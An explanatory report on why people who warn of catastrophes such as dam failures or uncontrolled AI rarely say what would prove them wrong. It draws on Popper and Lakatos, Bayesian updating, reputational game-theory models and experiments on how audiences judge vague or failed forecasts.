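# Why people who warn of catastrophe avoid saying what would prove them wrong

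## What it means to say in advance what would disprove a warning

Epidemiologists warn of pandemics, engineers of failing dams and reactors, volcanologists of eruptions, and some computer scientists now warn of artificial intelligence that escapes human control. In this report, a *warner* is any person or organisation that publicly says a catastrophe may happen. Sceptics tend to ask warners what they would have to see to take the warning back. A definite answer is a *disconfirmation criterion*, an observation named in advance that would make the warner lower or withdraw the warning.

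Many people who warn of catastrophe never say what would prove them wrong. Critics take this as a sign that the warning has no basis, while the warners have reasons for it, some better than others. Judging between the critics and the warners requires knowing what a full answer would contain, because many of the answers that people accept would commit the warner to very little.

### The five parts of a criterion

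Suppose an engineer warns that water is eroding an old earth dam from the inside and that the dam may burst. The owner asks what would change her mind, and she says she will relax if the seepage looks all right. That is a start, but it lets her decide later what "all right" means. A complete answer has five parts.

| Part | The engineer's complete answer |
|---|---|
| Observation | Soil in the water that seeps out at the foot of the dam, measured daily |
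| Threshold | Never more than 50 milligrams per litre on three days running |
| Date | From now until 30 June 2029, provided the reservoir fills completely in at least two springs |
| Adjudicator (whoever decides whether the dam has met the test) | The state dam inspectorate, using its own gauge |
| What the warner will then believe or do | Cut her published estimate that the dam is eroding from 20% to below 10%, and announce the change at a public meeting |

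If any part is missing, she can keep up her warning whatever the samples show. With no threshold, she can treat even faint cloudiness as grounds for alarm. With no date, she can answer every clear sample with "not yet". If nobody has agreed on an adjudicator, she and the owner will look at the same sample and disagree about what it shows. Without a commitment to change her warning if the test goes against her, she could concede the result and go on warning as before. The condition that the reservoir be full matters too, because a half-empty reservoir puts little strain on a dam, so clear water in a drought would be weak evidence against her warning.

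People easily mistake a *trigger* for a criterion. A trigger is an observation, named in advance, that would start, step up or end a precaution regardless of what anyone then believes. Suppose the operator has promised to open the outlets and clear the valley if the soil passes 50 milligrams for three days. The operator would then do so even if the engineer herself suspected that the mud came from a landslip upstream.

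Evidence can also change an estimate without changing what should be done. If the water stayed clear until 2029, the engineer would have to lower her estimate of the chance of erosion, but the owner would not have to refill the reservoir. If erosion would eventually cause a burst, and a burst would cost a hundred times as much as the lost water, even an 8% chance of erosion is ample reason to keep the level low. So a warner who names a criterion for being wrong has not promised that the precautions will end if it is met. Nor has a company or ministry that publishes its triggers for action yet told anyone what would change its mind about the danger.

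### Popper's demand and what Lakatos did with it

The demand for criteria of this sort comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper (1962), in *Science*, the lecture that opens *Conjectures and Refutations*, traced it to Vienna in 1919, where his friends admired Marx's theory of history and the psychologies of Freud and Alfred Adler because these seemed to explain everything. Popper once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to him to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

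Popper contrasted this with Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend starlight, which Arthur Eddington's expedition tested in 1919 by photographing stars during an eclipse. If the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Few in Popper's circle believed at the time that Einstein was right. Popper's complaint about Adler's theory was that no human behaviour could count against it, not that it was wrong.

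Popper argued in a footnote that observations support a theory only if investigators make them as tests, so they must lay down "criteria of refutation" beforehand and agree which results would refute the theory. He added that the criteria must specify what would refute psychoanalysis itself, not merely one analyst's diagnosis. The same applies to warnings, because a warner can give up a date or one route to disaster and still predict the catastrophe.

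Popper described two ways of avoiding refutation. Astrologers made their prophecies so vague that they could hardly fail, which he called a soothsayer's trick. Marx's followers started with testable predictions, but when these failed, they reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper still thought an untestable theory could be important and might one day become testable, but until then it could not claim the support of evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of Copernicus's theory of a sun-centred universe, which at first yielded no prediction that could fail but which later astronomers found ways to test.

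*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Imre Lakatos, 1968) summarizes Popper's view that intellectual honesty means specifying precisely the conditions under which one would give up one's position, and that the refusal of Marxists and Freudians to do so is the hallmark of their dishonesty. Anyone who accuses a warner of bad faith for not naming such conditions is drawing on this passage, knowingly or not.

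In a later essay on the history of science, Lakatos granted that Popper's question had stumped the Freudians, then asked what observation would make Newtonians abandon Newton's mechanics and theory of gravitation as a whole. The Newtonians could scarcely answer either. Astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit did not fit the theory, and most physicists set the problem aside for later. If refusing to name a criterion proves dishonesty, then some of the best scientists who ever lived were dishonest.

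The Newtonians had an excuse, because no experiment tests one assumption alone. Lakatos imagined that planetary positions measured with the radio telescope at Jodrell Bank contradicted the best theory of gravity. Physicists could blame that theory or the theory of radio waves on which the telescope depends, and they couldn't tell from the readings alone which to blame. Our engineer could likewise blame the gauge. So the adjudicator has to be in place, and both sides have to accept the instrument, before the first sample comes in.

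Lakatos instead offered a way to judge revisions. He calls a series of theories progressive if each change predicts some new and unexpected fact and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away the last failure (Lakatos 1970, excerpts in *Science as Successful Prediction*). When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers defended Newton's theory by supposing an unseen planet, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune in 1846. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted this defense but rejected the Marxists' defense of their theory because their excuses predicted nothing.

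In the dam example, suppose the water stays clear and the engineer says the erosion is slower than she thought. Her warning is now worse unless she also draws a new prediction from this that could turn out wrong, such as that the crest will sink by three centimetres before the autumn. This seems to me the fairest test for someone who never said what would disprove their warning, but it needs several rounds of prediction. Lakatos admitted that checking the new predictions may take an indefinite time, and the dam might fail first.

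### Why "may happen" is harder to refute than "will happen by 2030"

"The dam will burst by the end of 2030" is false if the dam is still standing on 1 January 2031. "The dam may burst" is harder to refute because it gives no date and says "may" instead of "will". Without a date, the claim resembles "unicorns exist", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an example of a claim that nobody can definitively show to be false, because failing to see a unicorn in one place does not rule out unicorns somewhere else. Similarly, a decade without a disaster does not rule out a disaster later.

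The word "will" also makes a warning easier to disprove. Suppose someone says instead that there is a 20% chance a dam will burst by 2030. If it is still standing in 2031, she can say she thought that was the most likely outcome. Repeated forecasts provide more evidence, but slowly. If she correctly puts the chance at 10% a year, there is still about a 35% chance of ten years without a burst, and about a 4% chance of thirty. Saying "may" is not necessarily a dodge, because someone who believes the chance is 20% would mislead people by saying "will".

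If someone warns that a dam will burst, only the burst would prove the warning right, and by then the warning is no use. Any earlier test has to rely on a *precursor*, a smaller event that should appear first if the warning is right, such as mud in the water seeping from the dam. A warning is *unfalsifiable* if it is compatible with every observation anyone could make before the catastrophe. Critics now say this of warnings about AI.

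### Untestable in principle and untestable in practice

That charge can mean two different things. Suppose the engineer would take muddy water as proof of an open leak and clear water as proof of a hidden one. Her warning is then untestable in principle, and no number of gauges would help. The fault is hers, because she has arranged her beliefs so that nothing counts against them.

Other claims could be disproved only by a test too large to run in practice. In his 1972 article *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His best-known example concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses show that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit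 that regulators then accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Checking that directly would take about eight billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%.

This problem is worse for catastrophes. Weinberg considered a reactor accident with an estimated chance of one in ten million per reactor per year. Engineers calculate such figures by multiplying the failure rates of components. Weinberg distrusted the results, partly because nobody can prove that the list of possible failures is complete. Measuring the rate directly would require building about 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even then, if the estimate were right, those ten million reactor-years would produce only one accident on average, and the chance of seeing none would be more than a third.

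Safety is no easier to prove than danger. Weinberg pointed out that no finite experiment can show that something is totally harmless. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Attack on Science from the Sociology of Knowledge* (1986) repeats the physicist Harvey Brooks's remark that nobody can prove an event impossible unless a law of nature forbids it. Someone who will withdraw a warning only if the harm is proved impossible has therefore set a test that no evidence could pass. A disconfirmation criterion requires only an observation that would make the hazard less likely.

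Some warnings that cannot be tested now may become testable later. A letter to the journal *Minerva* in reply to Weinberg, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. Someone whose warning could be tested with better instruments can at least say which instruments. Regulators often cannot wait for them, and the National Academy of Engineering volume advises regulators to recast their questions, roughly as a trigger does, so that regulation does not depend on answering questions that science cannot answer.

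### How much a missing precursor should change a warner's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much the engineer should change her mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the dam is eroding. She estimates a 70% chance that mud will appear by the set date if the dam is eroding, and a 10% chance that it will appear from some harmless cause if the dam is sound.

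Out of 1,000 dams like hers, 200 would be eroding and 800 would be sound. Mud appears at 140 of the eroding dams and 80 of the sound ones, so 140 of the 220 muddy dams, or about 64%, are eroding. The water stays clear at 60 eroding dams and 720 sound ones, so 60 of those 780, or about 8%, are eroding. Mud should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that her dam is eroding from 20% to 64%, and clear water should lower it to 8%.

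Now suppose that this kind of erosion muddies the water in only 20% of cases instead of 70%. Clear water then appears at 160 eroding dams and the same 720 sound ones, so about 18% of the 880 dams with clear water are eroding. She would wait until the date, see clear water, and hardly change her credence that the dam is eroding.

| | Hazard that usually gives notice | Hazard that gives little notice |
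|---|---|---|
| Chance of the precursor if the hazard is real | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of the precursor if it is not | 10% | 10% |
| Credence beforehand | 20% | 20% |
| Credence if the precursor appears | 64% | 33% |
| Credence if it does not appear | 8% | 18% |

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if the hazard is real than if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the observation. The engineer starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the hazard is real. If the hazard usually shows signs beforehand, the probability of clear water is 30% if the hazard is real and 90% if it is not, so the ratio is one third and her odds drop to 1 to 12. If it seldom shows signs, those probabilities are 80% and 90%, so the ratio is 8/9 and her odds drop only to 2 to 9. She would then need nine such periods of clear water in a row, each an independent chance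 to see mud, to lower her probability that the hazard is real to 8%.

If mud would raise the warner's credence, clear water has to lower it at least a little, because her credences after the two possible results, each weighted by that result's probability, must average out to the 20% she began with. She can reasonably dispute the size of the drop. A quiet year may be only weak evidence against a sudden hazard, so someone who warns of one and barely changes her mind will look stubborn but may be reasoning perfectly well.

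Someone who expected plenty of notice, saw none, and then claimed the hazard was always going to be sudden looks the same from outside as someone who had expected a sudden hazard all along. We can tell them apart only if they recorded how likely they thought advance notice was, whether 70% or 20%, before the date, which many warners decline to do.

### Four reasons for keeping quiet

Some warners fear that failing a test they stated publicly would damage their reputation, even if the warning was reasonable on the evidence they had. Others fear premature reassurance, or declaring a hazard absent or past while it can still cause harm, especially when the hazard is still changing. Some expect opponents to quote the test selectively or treat one good result as proof that all is well. And some doubt there is anyone both sides would trust to judge the result.

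## What formal models predict about warners who are judged on their record

In the dam example, clear water lowers the engineer's estimate from 20% to 8%, but the owner should still keep the reservoir low, according to a rule that weather forecasters use to decide when to warn. Anyone who follows that rule will often warn of events that don't happen. Economists have modelled how experts behave when they know others will judge them on such a record.

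### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L that has probability p. Doing nothing costs pL on average, so the precaution is worth taking whenever p is greater than C/L. For the dam, a burst costs a hundred times as much as the lost water, so C/L is 1%, far below both 20% and 8%.

To end the precaution, the engineer would need much stronger evidence. She starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the dam is eroding, and would have to reach 1 to 99, which is a probability of 1%. Dividing 1/4 by 1/99 gives 24.75, so clear water would have to be about 25 times likelier at a sound dam than at an eroding one. In the example it is only three times likelier, at 90% for sound dams and 30% for eroding ones. If 90% of sound dams have clear water, no more than 3.6% of eroding dams could have it, so over 96% of them would have to show mud by the date.

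Repeating the test is more practical. Three independent periods of clear water, each three times more likely if the dam is sound, together favor a sound dam by 27 to 1 and lower her estimate to 0.9%. If this kind of erosion seldom muddies the water, she would need 28 such periods to reach the same estimate. So she should announce two thresholds, one at which she will lower her estimate and a much stricter one at which she will agree that the owner can refill the reservoir.

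The cost-loss rule also makes *false alarms*, warnings not followed by the predicted harm, a normal result of good judgment. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. They valued an hour of help from six villagers at $60 and the three sheep a wolf might kill at $600. C/L is then 10%, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Even if his probabilities are reliable, as many as 90% of his cries could be false alarms. For the dam, with C/L at 1%, the figure could be as high as 99%.

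The villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms, so Roulston and Smith also modelled an audience that obeys less often as false alarms increase. In their simplest version, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the share of people who obey equals the threshold for warning, so a forecaster who warns at 30% gets 30% compliance. If the precaution costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58% instead of close to zero. The UK's Met Office used a similar figure, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

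A forecaster who can only warn or stay silent may therefore do better by holding back many warnings that the cost-loss rule would justify. For rare disasters, though, this higher threshold cuts average costs by less than 5% if people obey only near-certain forecasts and such forecasts almost never occur. Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to publish the probability and let users decide how to respond.

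### A warner with a reputation to lose

Even if a warner publishes probabilities, her audience may remember only whether the predicted event happened. Suppose the engineer can announce that mud will appear by the set date and that she will withdraw her warning if it does not. With invented payoffs, her reputation rises by 1 point if mud appears and falls by 3 if it does not. If she names no test, her reputation does not change.

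If she thinks mud will appear with probability p, her expected gain from predicting it is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 75%. At 90% she expects to gain 0.6 points, so she commits to the prediction. But in the dam example mud appears at 220 of 1,000 dams, so p is 22% and she would expect to lose 2.12 points. She therefore says only that the dam may burst.

Even if a borehole convinced the engineer beyond doubt that the dam was eroding, she would still expect to lose 0.2 points by committing, because mud appears at only 70% of eroding dams. An incompetent engineer who faces the same payoffs but has no idea what is happening inside the dam also stays vague. The owner therefore hears two vague warnings and cannot tell which engineer is competent.

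These results depend on the payoffs. At 22%, the engineer would commit if a miss lost her less than about 0.28 points, or if an audience that disliked vagueness deducted more than 2.12 points when she named no test. Only experiments can show how real audiences react.

### Experts who want to look well informed

The audience in that example applies the same penalty however hard the prediction was. A more sensible audience would work out what each success or failure reveals about the expert. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models such an audience ("cheap talk" is economists' term for messages that take no money or effort to send).

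In the model, an expert receives a private signal about some fact, such as whether a disaster is coming. More able experts get more accurate signals, but in the basic version the expert does not know her own ability. She sends a report to an evaluator, who later learns the truth, compares it with the report, and revises his opinion of her ability by Bayes' rule. She cares only about making that opinion as high as possible.

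In the simplest case, there are two possible outcomes, and an expert receives a signal pointing to one of them. Being right raises her reputation and being wrong lowers it, so she wants to report whichever outcome is more likely. Suppose experts' signals are right 80% of the time on average, and everyone starts out thinking that the disaster has a 5% chance. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 end in disaster, and the signal correctly points to disaster in 40 of them. It also wrongly points to disaster in 190 of the other 950. An expert whose signal points to disaster should therefore put the chance of disaster at 40 in 230, or 17%, so it is best for her reputation to report that nothing will happen.

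The evaluator learns nothing from the warner's statement, because he knows she would say the same thing whichever signal she had. With signals that are right 80% of the time, honest reporting is possible only if the disaster's initial probability is between 20% and 80%. For a disaster with an initial probability of 1%, the signals would have to be right at least 99% of the time.

Unlike the engineer, this expert goes along with the common view that there will be no disaster, because that suits her better than giving a vague warning. This may explain why a specialist keeps a worry to herself, but it poorly explains why someone warns in public for years without naming a test.

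The model predicts something closer to vague warnings when signals can vary in strength. If the evaluator took every report at face value, an expert with an extreme signal would usually report a milder one, because evaluators tend to attribute extreme predictions to noise. But evaluators can foresee this, so they stop believing precise reports. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, for almost all initial beliefs and preferences, experts will not be completely honest. There are special exceptions, such as when a signal is always either perfectly accurate or pure noise.

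*Professional Advice* (1999), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that experts can still convey the direction of their information but not its strength, because they can at best send one of two messages. A warner could credibly say that a dam is more dangerous than people think, but nobody would have reason to believe her if she put the risk at 20% rather than 12%. Competition between experts does not generally help. Each reports as she would if she were the only expert, provided that their signals are independent given the truth and their own ability, and that the market does not reward only the expert who looks best.

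Experts who know how able they are behave differently. In the two-signal case, able experts report an alarming signal even if they still think disaster unlikely, while less able experts with the same signal report it only some of the time. An alarming report is therefore a sign of ability, which partly protects the expert's reputation even if nothing happens. In one version of the model, where the evaluator expects experts to state their best estimates, experts have a reason to exaggerate.

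This counts against the prediction that competent and incompetent warners will both stay vague. If only confident warners dared to name a test, naming one would be evidence of competence, and a warner who failed it would lose less than 3 points. That would happen only if the audience thought about why someone would take the risk. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of the theory by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more honestly when the outcome was more uncertain, as predicted, but two other patterns did not fit the standard theory.

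### Why demanding a falsifiable theory may not expose ignorance

An audience could apply Popper's demand for falsifiability by listening only to people who say what would prove them wrong. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011), in *Falsifiability*, showed that people who know nothing can pass this test by choosing their claims strategically.

The working paper Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) begins with the example of an urn containing balls of up to n colours. Alice does not know the mix, but Bob says he does. Alice will pay him only for a prediction that could fail, so he must declare at least one colour impossible. She will fine him if a ball of that colour comes out.

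Suppose there are 100 colours in the urn, and Alice pays Bob $10 to name one that will not come out, but fines him $500 if it does. If Bob has looked inside, he can name the rarest colour, which has at most a 1% chance of coming out, so he expects to pay no more than $5 in fines. If he has not looked, he can pick a colour at random. His chance of being fined is then 1% whatever is in the urn, so he expects to pay $5 and keep $5. Alice could deter an ignorant Bob by raising the fine above $1,000, but if the colours were evenly mixed, this would also deter a Bob who had looked.

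More data does not solve the problem. Suppose Alice watches a coin forever and demands a theory that always rules out some future sequence of tosses. Bob picks a random sequence of ten heads and tails and predicts that the first ten tosses won't match it. He does the same with a random sequence of 11 for the next 11 tosses, 12 for the next 12, and so on. The chance that any of these predictions fails is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 and so on, or 1/512 in total (about 0.2%). Bob's theory always meets Alice's demand, but it will almost certainly never be refuted, however the coin behaves.

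A warner who knows nothing about dams could promise to withdraw her warning if the seepage contains exactly 17 milligrams of soil per litre on ten days running. This gives critics a test, but the reading is very unlikely whether or not the dam is sound. Critics should therefore also ask for the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the reading would be if the dam were sound than if it were not, because a useful test is one that a false warning would probably fail.

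Olszewski and Sandroni assume that an expert's knowledge is fixed. If an informed expert can gather more evidence before committing to a theory, requiring the theory to be falsifiable can distinguish him from an ignorant expert. For example, the engineer could drill a borehole before she says what would prove her wrong.

Paying experts when they turn out to be right works no better. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that, under some technical conditions, an ignorant expert will accept any such contract that an informed expert would accept. An expert who could learn the truth at a very small cost would rather save the money and choose a theory at random.

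They did find a contract based on refutation that separates the two, and they explain it with Popper's example of white swans. Alice sees one swan at a time, and Bob gives her a theory of how likely each is to be white. She uses it to calculate a number m such that, if Bob's theory is right, the chance that the first non-white swan appears only after m or more white ones is at most 1%. She pays Bob 2 cents at the start and fines him $1 if this happens.

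If Bob knows the true probabilities, he expects to pay at most 1 cent in fines, so he accepts. If he knows nothing, choosing his theory by lottery no longer protects him. For any lottery, there is a run of white swans so long that at least 98% of the theories he might draw would have ruled it out as too unlikely. If the first non-white swan comes right after that run, he will almost certainly pay the fine. The model assumes that an ignorant Bob judges each option by its worst outcome, so he turns the contract down, though a more optimistic Bob might accept it.

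Popper's test required the theory to rule out some event, whereas here Alice chooses an event that is very unlikely under the theory. This contract is much less useful for catastrophes. If white swans stand for quiet years and the first non-white swan stands for the catastrophe, a warner pays a fine when the catastrophe comes later than her theory allows, but not when it never comes, which is the case her critics worry about. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that their simple contract catches ignorant experts only in this narrow set of histories, and they mention a more complex one that catches them in many more.

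*Claim Validation* (2014) describes a condition that is easier to apply to warnings. A tester can catch ignorant experts if experts must accept that a general claim is probably true once there is enough evidence for it, but not if they may doubt it no matter how much evidence there is. The engineer would therefore have to agree in advance how many clear samples would oblige her to accept that the dam is probably sound.

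### Hiding the test from people who would game it

People who know exactly how they will be measured can sometimes improve their score without improving what it is meant to measure, such as safety. American law schools, for example, cut full-time enrollment to raise the median test scores that *U.S. News* used in its published ranking formula. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when hiding part of the scoring rule reduces this kind of gaming.

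In one model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. Some workers find the first task harder and others find the second harder, but the employer does not know which kind a worker is. If the employer publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, the worker concentrates on whichever gives the better return for the effort. Even letting workers choose between sets of published rates cannot get both kinds to put effort into both tasks.

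The employer can instead announce two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, and toss a coin to choose between them. The worker must divide the effort before knowing the result. A worker who dislikes risk will then work on both tasks as insurance. Suppose the worker is paid only for the task the coin selects. As long as the worker puts some effort into both, the effort on the easier task exceeds the effort on the harder one by ln λ / (rβ), where λ is how many times more burdensome effort on the harder task is, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and β is the rate of pay. Doubling r therefore halves the gap.

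But the employer has to compensate the worker for the extra risk. Published rates are better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker does not mind risk much, or if the employer does not care enough about balance. Otherwise, hiding the weights is better if the worker only slightly prefers one task, if the measurement errors on the two tasks are small or closely correlated, or if the worker strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are accurate.

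In the dam example, the operator is in the worker's position. If the engineer announces that only soil in the seepage counts, an operator who wants to refill the reservoir could let the mud settle in a pond before the water reaches the gauge. The engineer could prevent this by naming three measurements (soil in the seepage, water pressure inside the dam and sinking of the crest), setting a threshold for each, and asking the state inspectorate to choose at random, at the end, which one will count. The operator would then have to keep all three within limits, which is hard to do without repairing the dam.

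This arrangement hides which test will count, but everyone knows the possible tests and that one of them will decide the matter, so it does not justify naming no tests at all. Ederer and colleagues note that the employer can also discourage gaming by choosing between the two schemes after the work is done. But a warner with that freedom could choose whichever measurement looked worst and keep up her warning. Hiding the test is also unnecessary when the hazard, such as a volcano, cannot respond to it.

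### Warners who are unpaid, sincere or judged by partisans

Alice's swan contract works because she pays Bob 2 cents before testing him. Without that payment, even an informed Bob would refuse, because he would have nothing to gain and a small chance of being fined. Many warners are in the same position, since nobody pays them to name a test and failing it could embarrass them, so their refusal is weak evidence that they know nothing. Ottaviani and Sørensen also point out that explicit payments could restore honest reporting, although they leave such payments out of most of their analysis.

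The expert in this model also cares only about her reputation, whereas a sincere warner cares whether the dam bursts. If naming a test would persuade the owner to lower the reservoir, a sincere warner might accept an expected loss of 2.12 points. But the same concern could stop her from naming a test if she expects the owner to refill the reservoir after the first clear result.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also assume that the expert's report affects neither the outcome nor what the evaluator can learn about it. Warnings that people heed violate this assumption. If the owner lowers the water and the dam holds, the engineer's record contains a warning and no burst, just as it would if the dam had been sound. Lowering the water also prevents a valid test of her warning, because the test counts only if the reservoir fills. Judging warners by how many disasters followed their warnings therefore penalises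 those whose warnings worked.

The evaluator in the model has no stake in the answer, but many real audiences do. If the engineer cares only about supporters who give her 1 point for a hit and forgive every miss, she will name a test whether or not she knows anything about dams, because she can't lose points. If she cares only about opponents who ignore hits and take off 3 points for a miss, she will never name a test she might fail, however much she knows. In both cases, a neutral observer learns nothing about her competence from whether she named one.

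## Experiments on how audiences judge vague, precise and failed warnings

In the dam example, the engineer stayed vague because the invented payoffs penalised a failed prediction but not vagueness. Psychologists have measured how much credibility advisers actually lose by being wrong or vague, and a few have studied whether admitting a mistake restores any of it. No published experiment seems to compare a warner who named a disconfirmation criterion and failed it with one who never named any, so the answer has to come from studies of related questions.

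### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) came closest to that comparison. In its first study, 184 people, nearly all students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, and better guesses earned them more lottery tickets. A fictional adviser gave a ten-pound range for each stranger's weight and the probability that it was right. Confident advisers gave an average probability of 95%, and unconfident ones 30%. On the first five photographs the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each guess.

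Participants rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones when the advisers were right (an average of 4.00 versus 3.67 out of 5), but less credible when they were wrong (2.23 versus 2.84).

The second study, with 377 people, also varied whether participants found out how the adviser had done.

| Average credibility rating | No feedback | Feedback, adviser always right | Feedback, adviser always wrong |
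|---|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | 3.54 | 4.41 | 2.39 |
| Unconfident adviser | 3.20 | 4.27 | 2.98 |

Someone who warns of a distant catastrophe without naming a test is roughly in the position of an adviser whose audience gets no feedback. If she names a test with a date, her audience will find out whether she was right. A confident adviser gains 0.87 points from feedback if she is right and loses 1.15 if she is wrong, so she should want feedback only if her chance of being right is above 57%. An unconfident adviser gains 1.07 and loses only 0.22, so she should want it whenever her chance is above 17%.

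The engineer put the chance of mud at 22%. On these figures, she would lose by announcing confidently that mud will appear, but would gain very slightly by naming the same test and sounding as unsure as she is. The invented payoffs left out this option because they treated a precise prediction as a confident one. In Sah and colleagues' study, the unconfident advisers named a ten-pound range, as exact as the one the confident advisers gave.

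The 17% is only a rough guide. It depends on the assumption that ratings rise in step with the share of correct answers. It also comes from groups of about 30 people who each saw five hits or five misses in a row, whereas a warner may be tested only once in her career.

Sah and colleagues also measured influence, by how far participants moved their own guesses towards the adviser's. Participants who got no feedback moved 93% of the way to a confident adviser's answer and 60% of the way to an unconfident one's. A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. In that group, 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. So a warner who sounds certain and names no test gets more influence and less scrutiny. That would tempt even someone who doesn't care about her reputation and only wants the dam made safe.

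Other laboratory work suggests that people have some reason to fear for their credibility. In the experiment by Meloso and colleagues, evaluators put more weight on whether a report came true than they should have according to the theory of reputation. Yet many reporters told the truth even when it was against their interest. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) gave some participants private information about an investment and let them advise the others. These advisers protected their credibility by not recommending investments that might have paid off.

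### False alarms about icy roads

The cost-loss rule implies that even a good forecaster's warnings of danger will often be false alarms. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), LeClerc tested how people respond to a series of false alarms. He and Susan Joslyn published the experiment as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015).

LeClerc's 354 participants, psychology students at the University of Washington, decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of a virtual budget, and a freeze on untreated roads cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of a freeze was 20% or more. A computer aid advised most of them on whether to salt. He varied how likely a freeze had to be before the aid advised salting. The roads froze on 18 nights in every version.

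| Aid advises salting at | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Compliance means how often people's choices matched the advice, compared with people who got none, so a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference. As false alarms became rarer, trust rose by less than half a point on the six-point scale. Compliance rose at first, then collapsed at the 40% threshold, where participants said they trusted the aid but in practice ignored it. At that threshold the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and LeClerc suspected that those misses put people off.

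LeClerc also compared Roulston and Smith's two remedies, warning less often and publishing the probability. Among students who saw only the advice, warning less often, by raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Keeping the threshold at 20% and telling students the chance of a freeze raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that increase could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

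This is good evidence for publishing probabilities, but it covers a narrow range of track records. More than half of even the most cautious aid's warnings were wrong, so the students never saw a forecaster who seldom raised a false alarm. They also never saw a forecaster whose warnings failed 99% of the time, which the cost-loss rule would allow for the dam. The students saw the temperature whether or not they had salted, so they could always tell a false alarm from a sensible precaution, unlike a dam owner who has lowered the reservoir.

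### Words, numbers and ranges

Many warners avoid numbers because they think a word such as "may" or "unlikely" is harder to hold against them. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested what happens to a forecaster's credibility when an event with a stated chance of 20% occurs.

In the first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist said that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, or that there was a "20% likelihood" of it, or used both the word and the number. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres, and rated again. Ratings fell for all three formats, most for the word alone and least for the number alone. The format accounted for about 8% of the variation in how far credibility ratings fell (a partial eta squared of 0.08) and 22% of the variation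 in how correct people thought the forecast had been.

The second experiment asked 243 people about a flood or a forest fire and gave almost the same result. A forecaster who said "10–30%" was judged no worse than one who said "20%". The third, with 246 people, found no significant difference between 20%, 15–25% and 10–30%. So someone who is unsure of the exact probability can give a range instead of using words. The choice between words and numbers did not change what people in any of the experiments said they would do, such as evacuating the city or paying more for insurance.

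But these forecasters had reassured people about something that then happened, whereas a warner usually fails when nothing happens. The same three researchers had tested a case closer to the warner's in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, where an event described as "likely" did not occur, and found that words and numbers did equally well. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also found no advantage for numbers when the stated probability was high. When it was low and the event did not happen, forecasters who had used words were judged more favourably than those who had used numbers.

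This finding complicates the advice that warners should use numbers. If the engineer gives a 20% chance of a burst, the dam will hold four times out of five, and the experiment suggests that in those cases she would have looked better calling a burst "unlikely". The number protects her in the fifth case, when the dam bursts and people ask why she did not put more emphasis on the risk. But warners say "may" rather than "unlikely", and "may" draws attention to the event instead of its absence. Jenkins and colleagues expected phrases of that kind, such as "a chance", to hold up about as well as numbers after an unexpected outcome, but they did not test any.

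Audiences seem less tolerant of vagueness about how bad things could get. For *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the social psychologist Lauren Howe and four colleagues showed predictions of sea-level rise to a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some read only that the oceans would rise about four feet. Others also read a worst case of seven feet, or both the worst case and a best case of one foot. Half the participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways.

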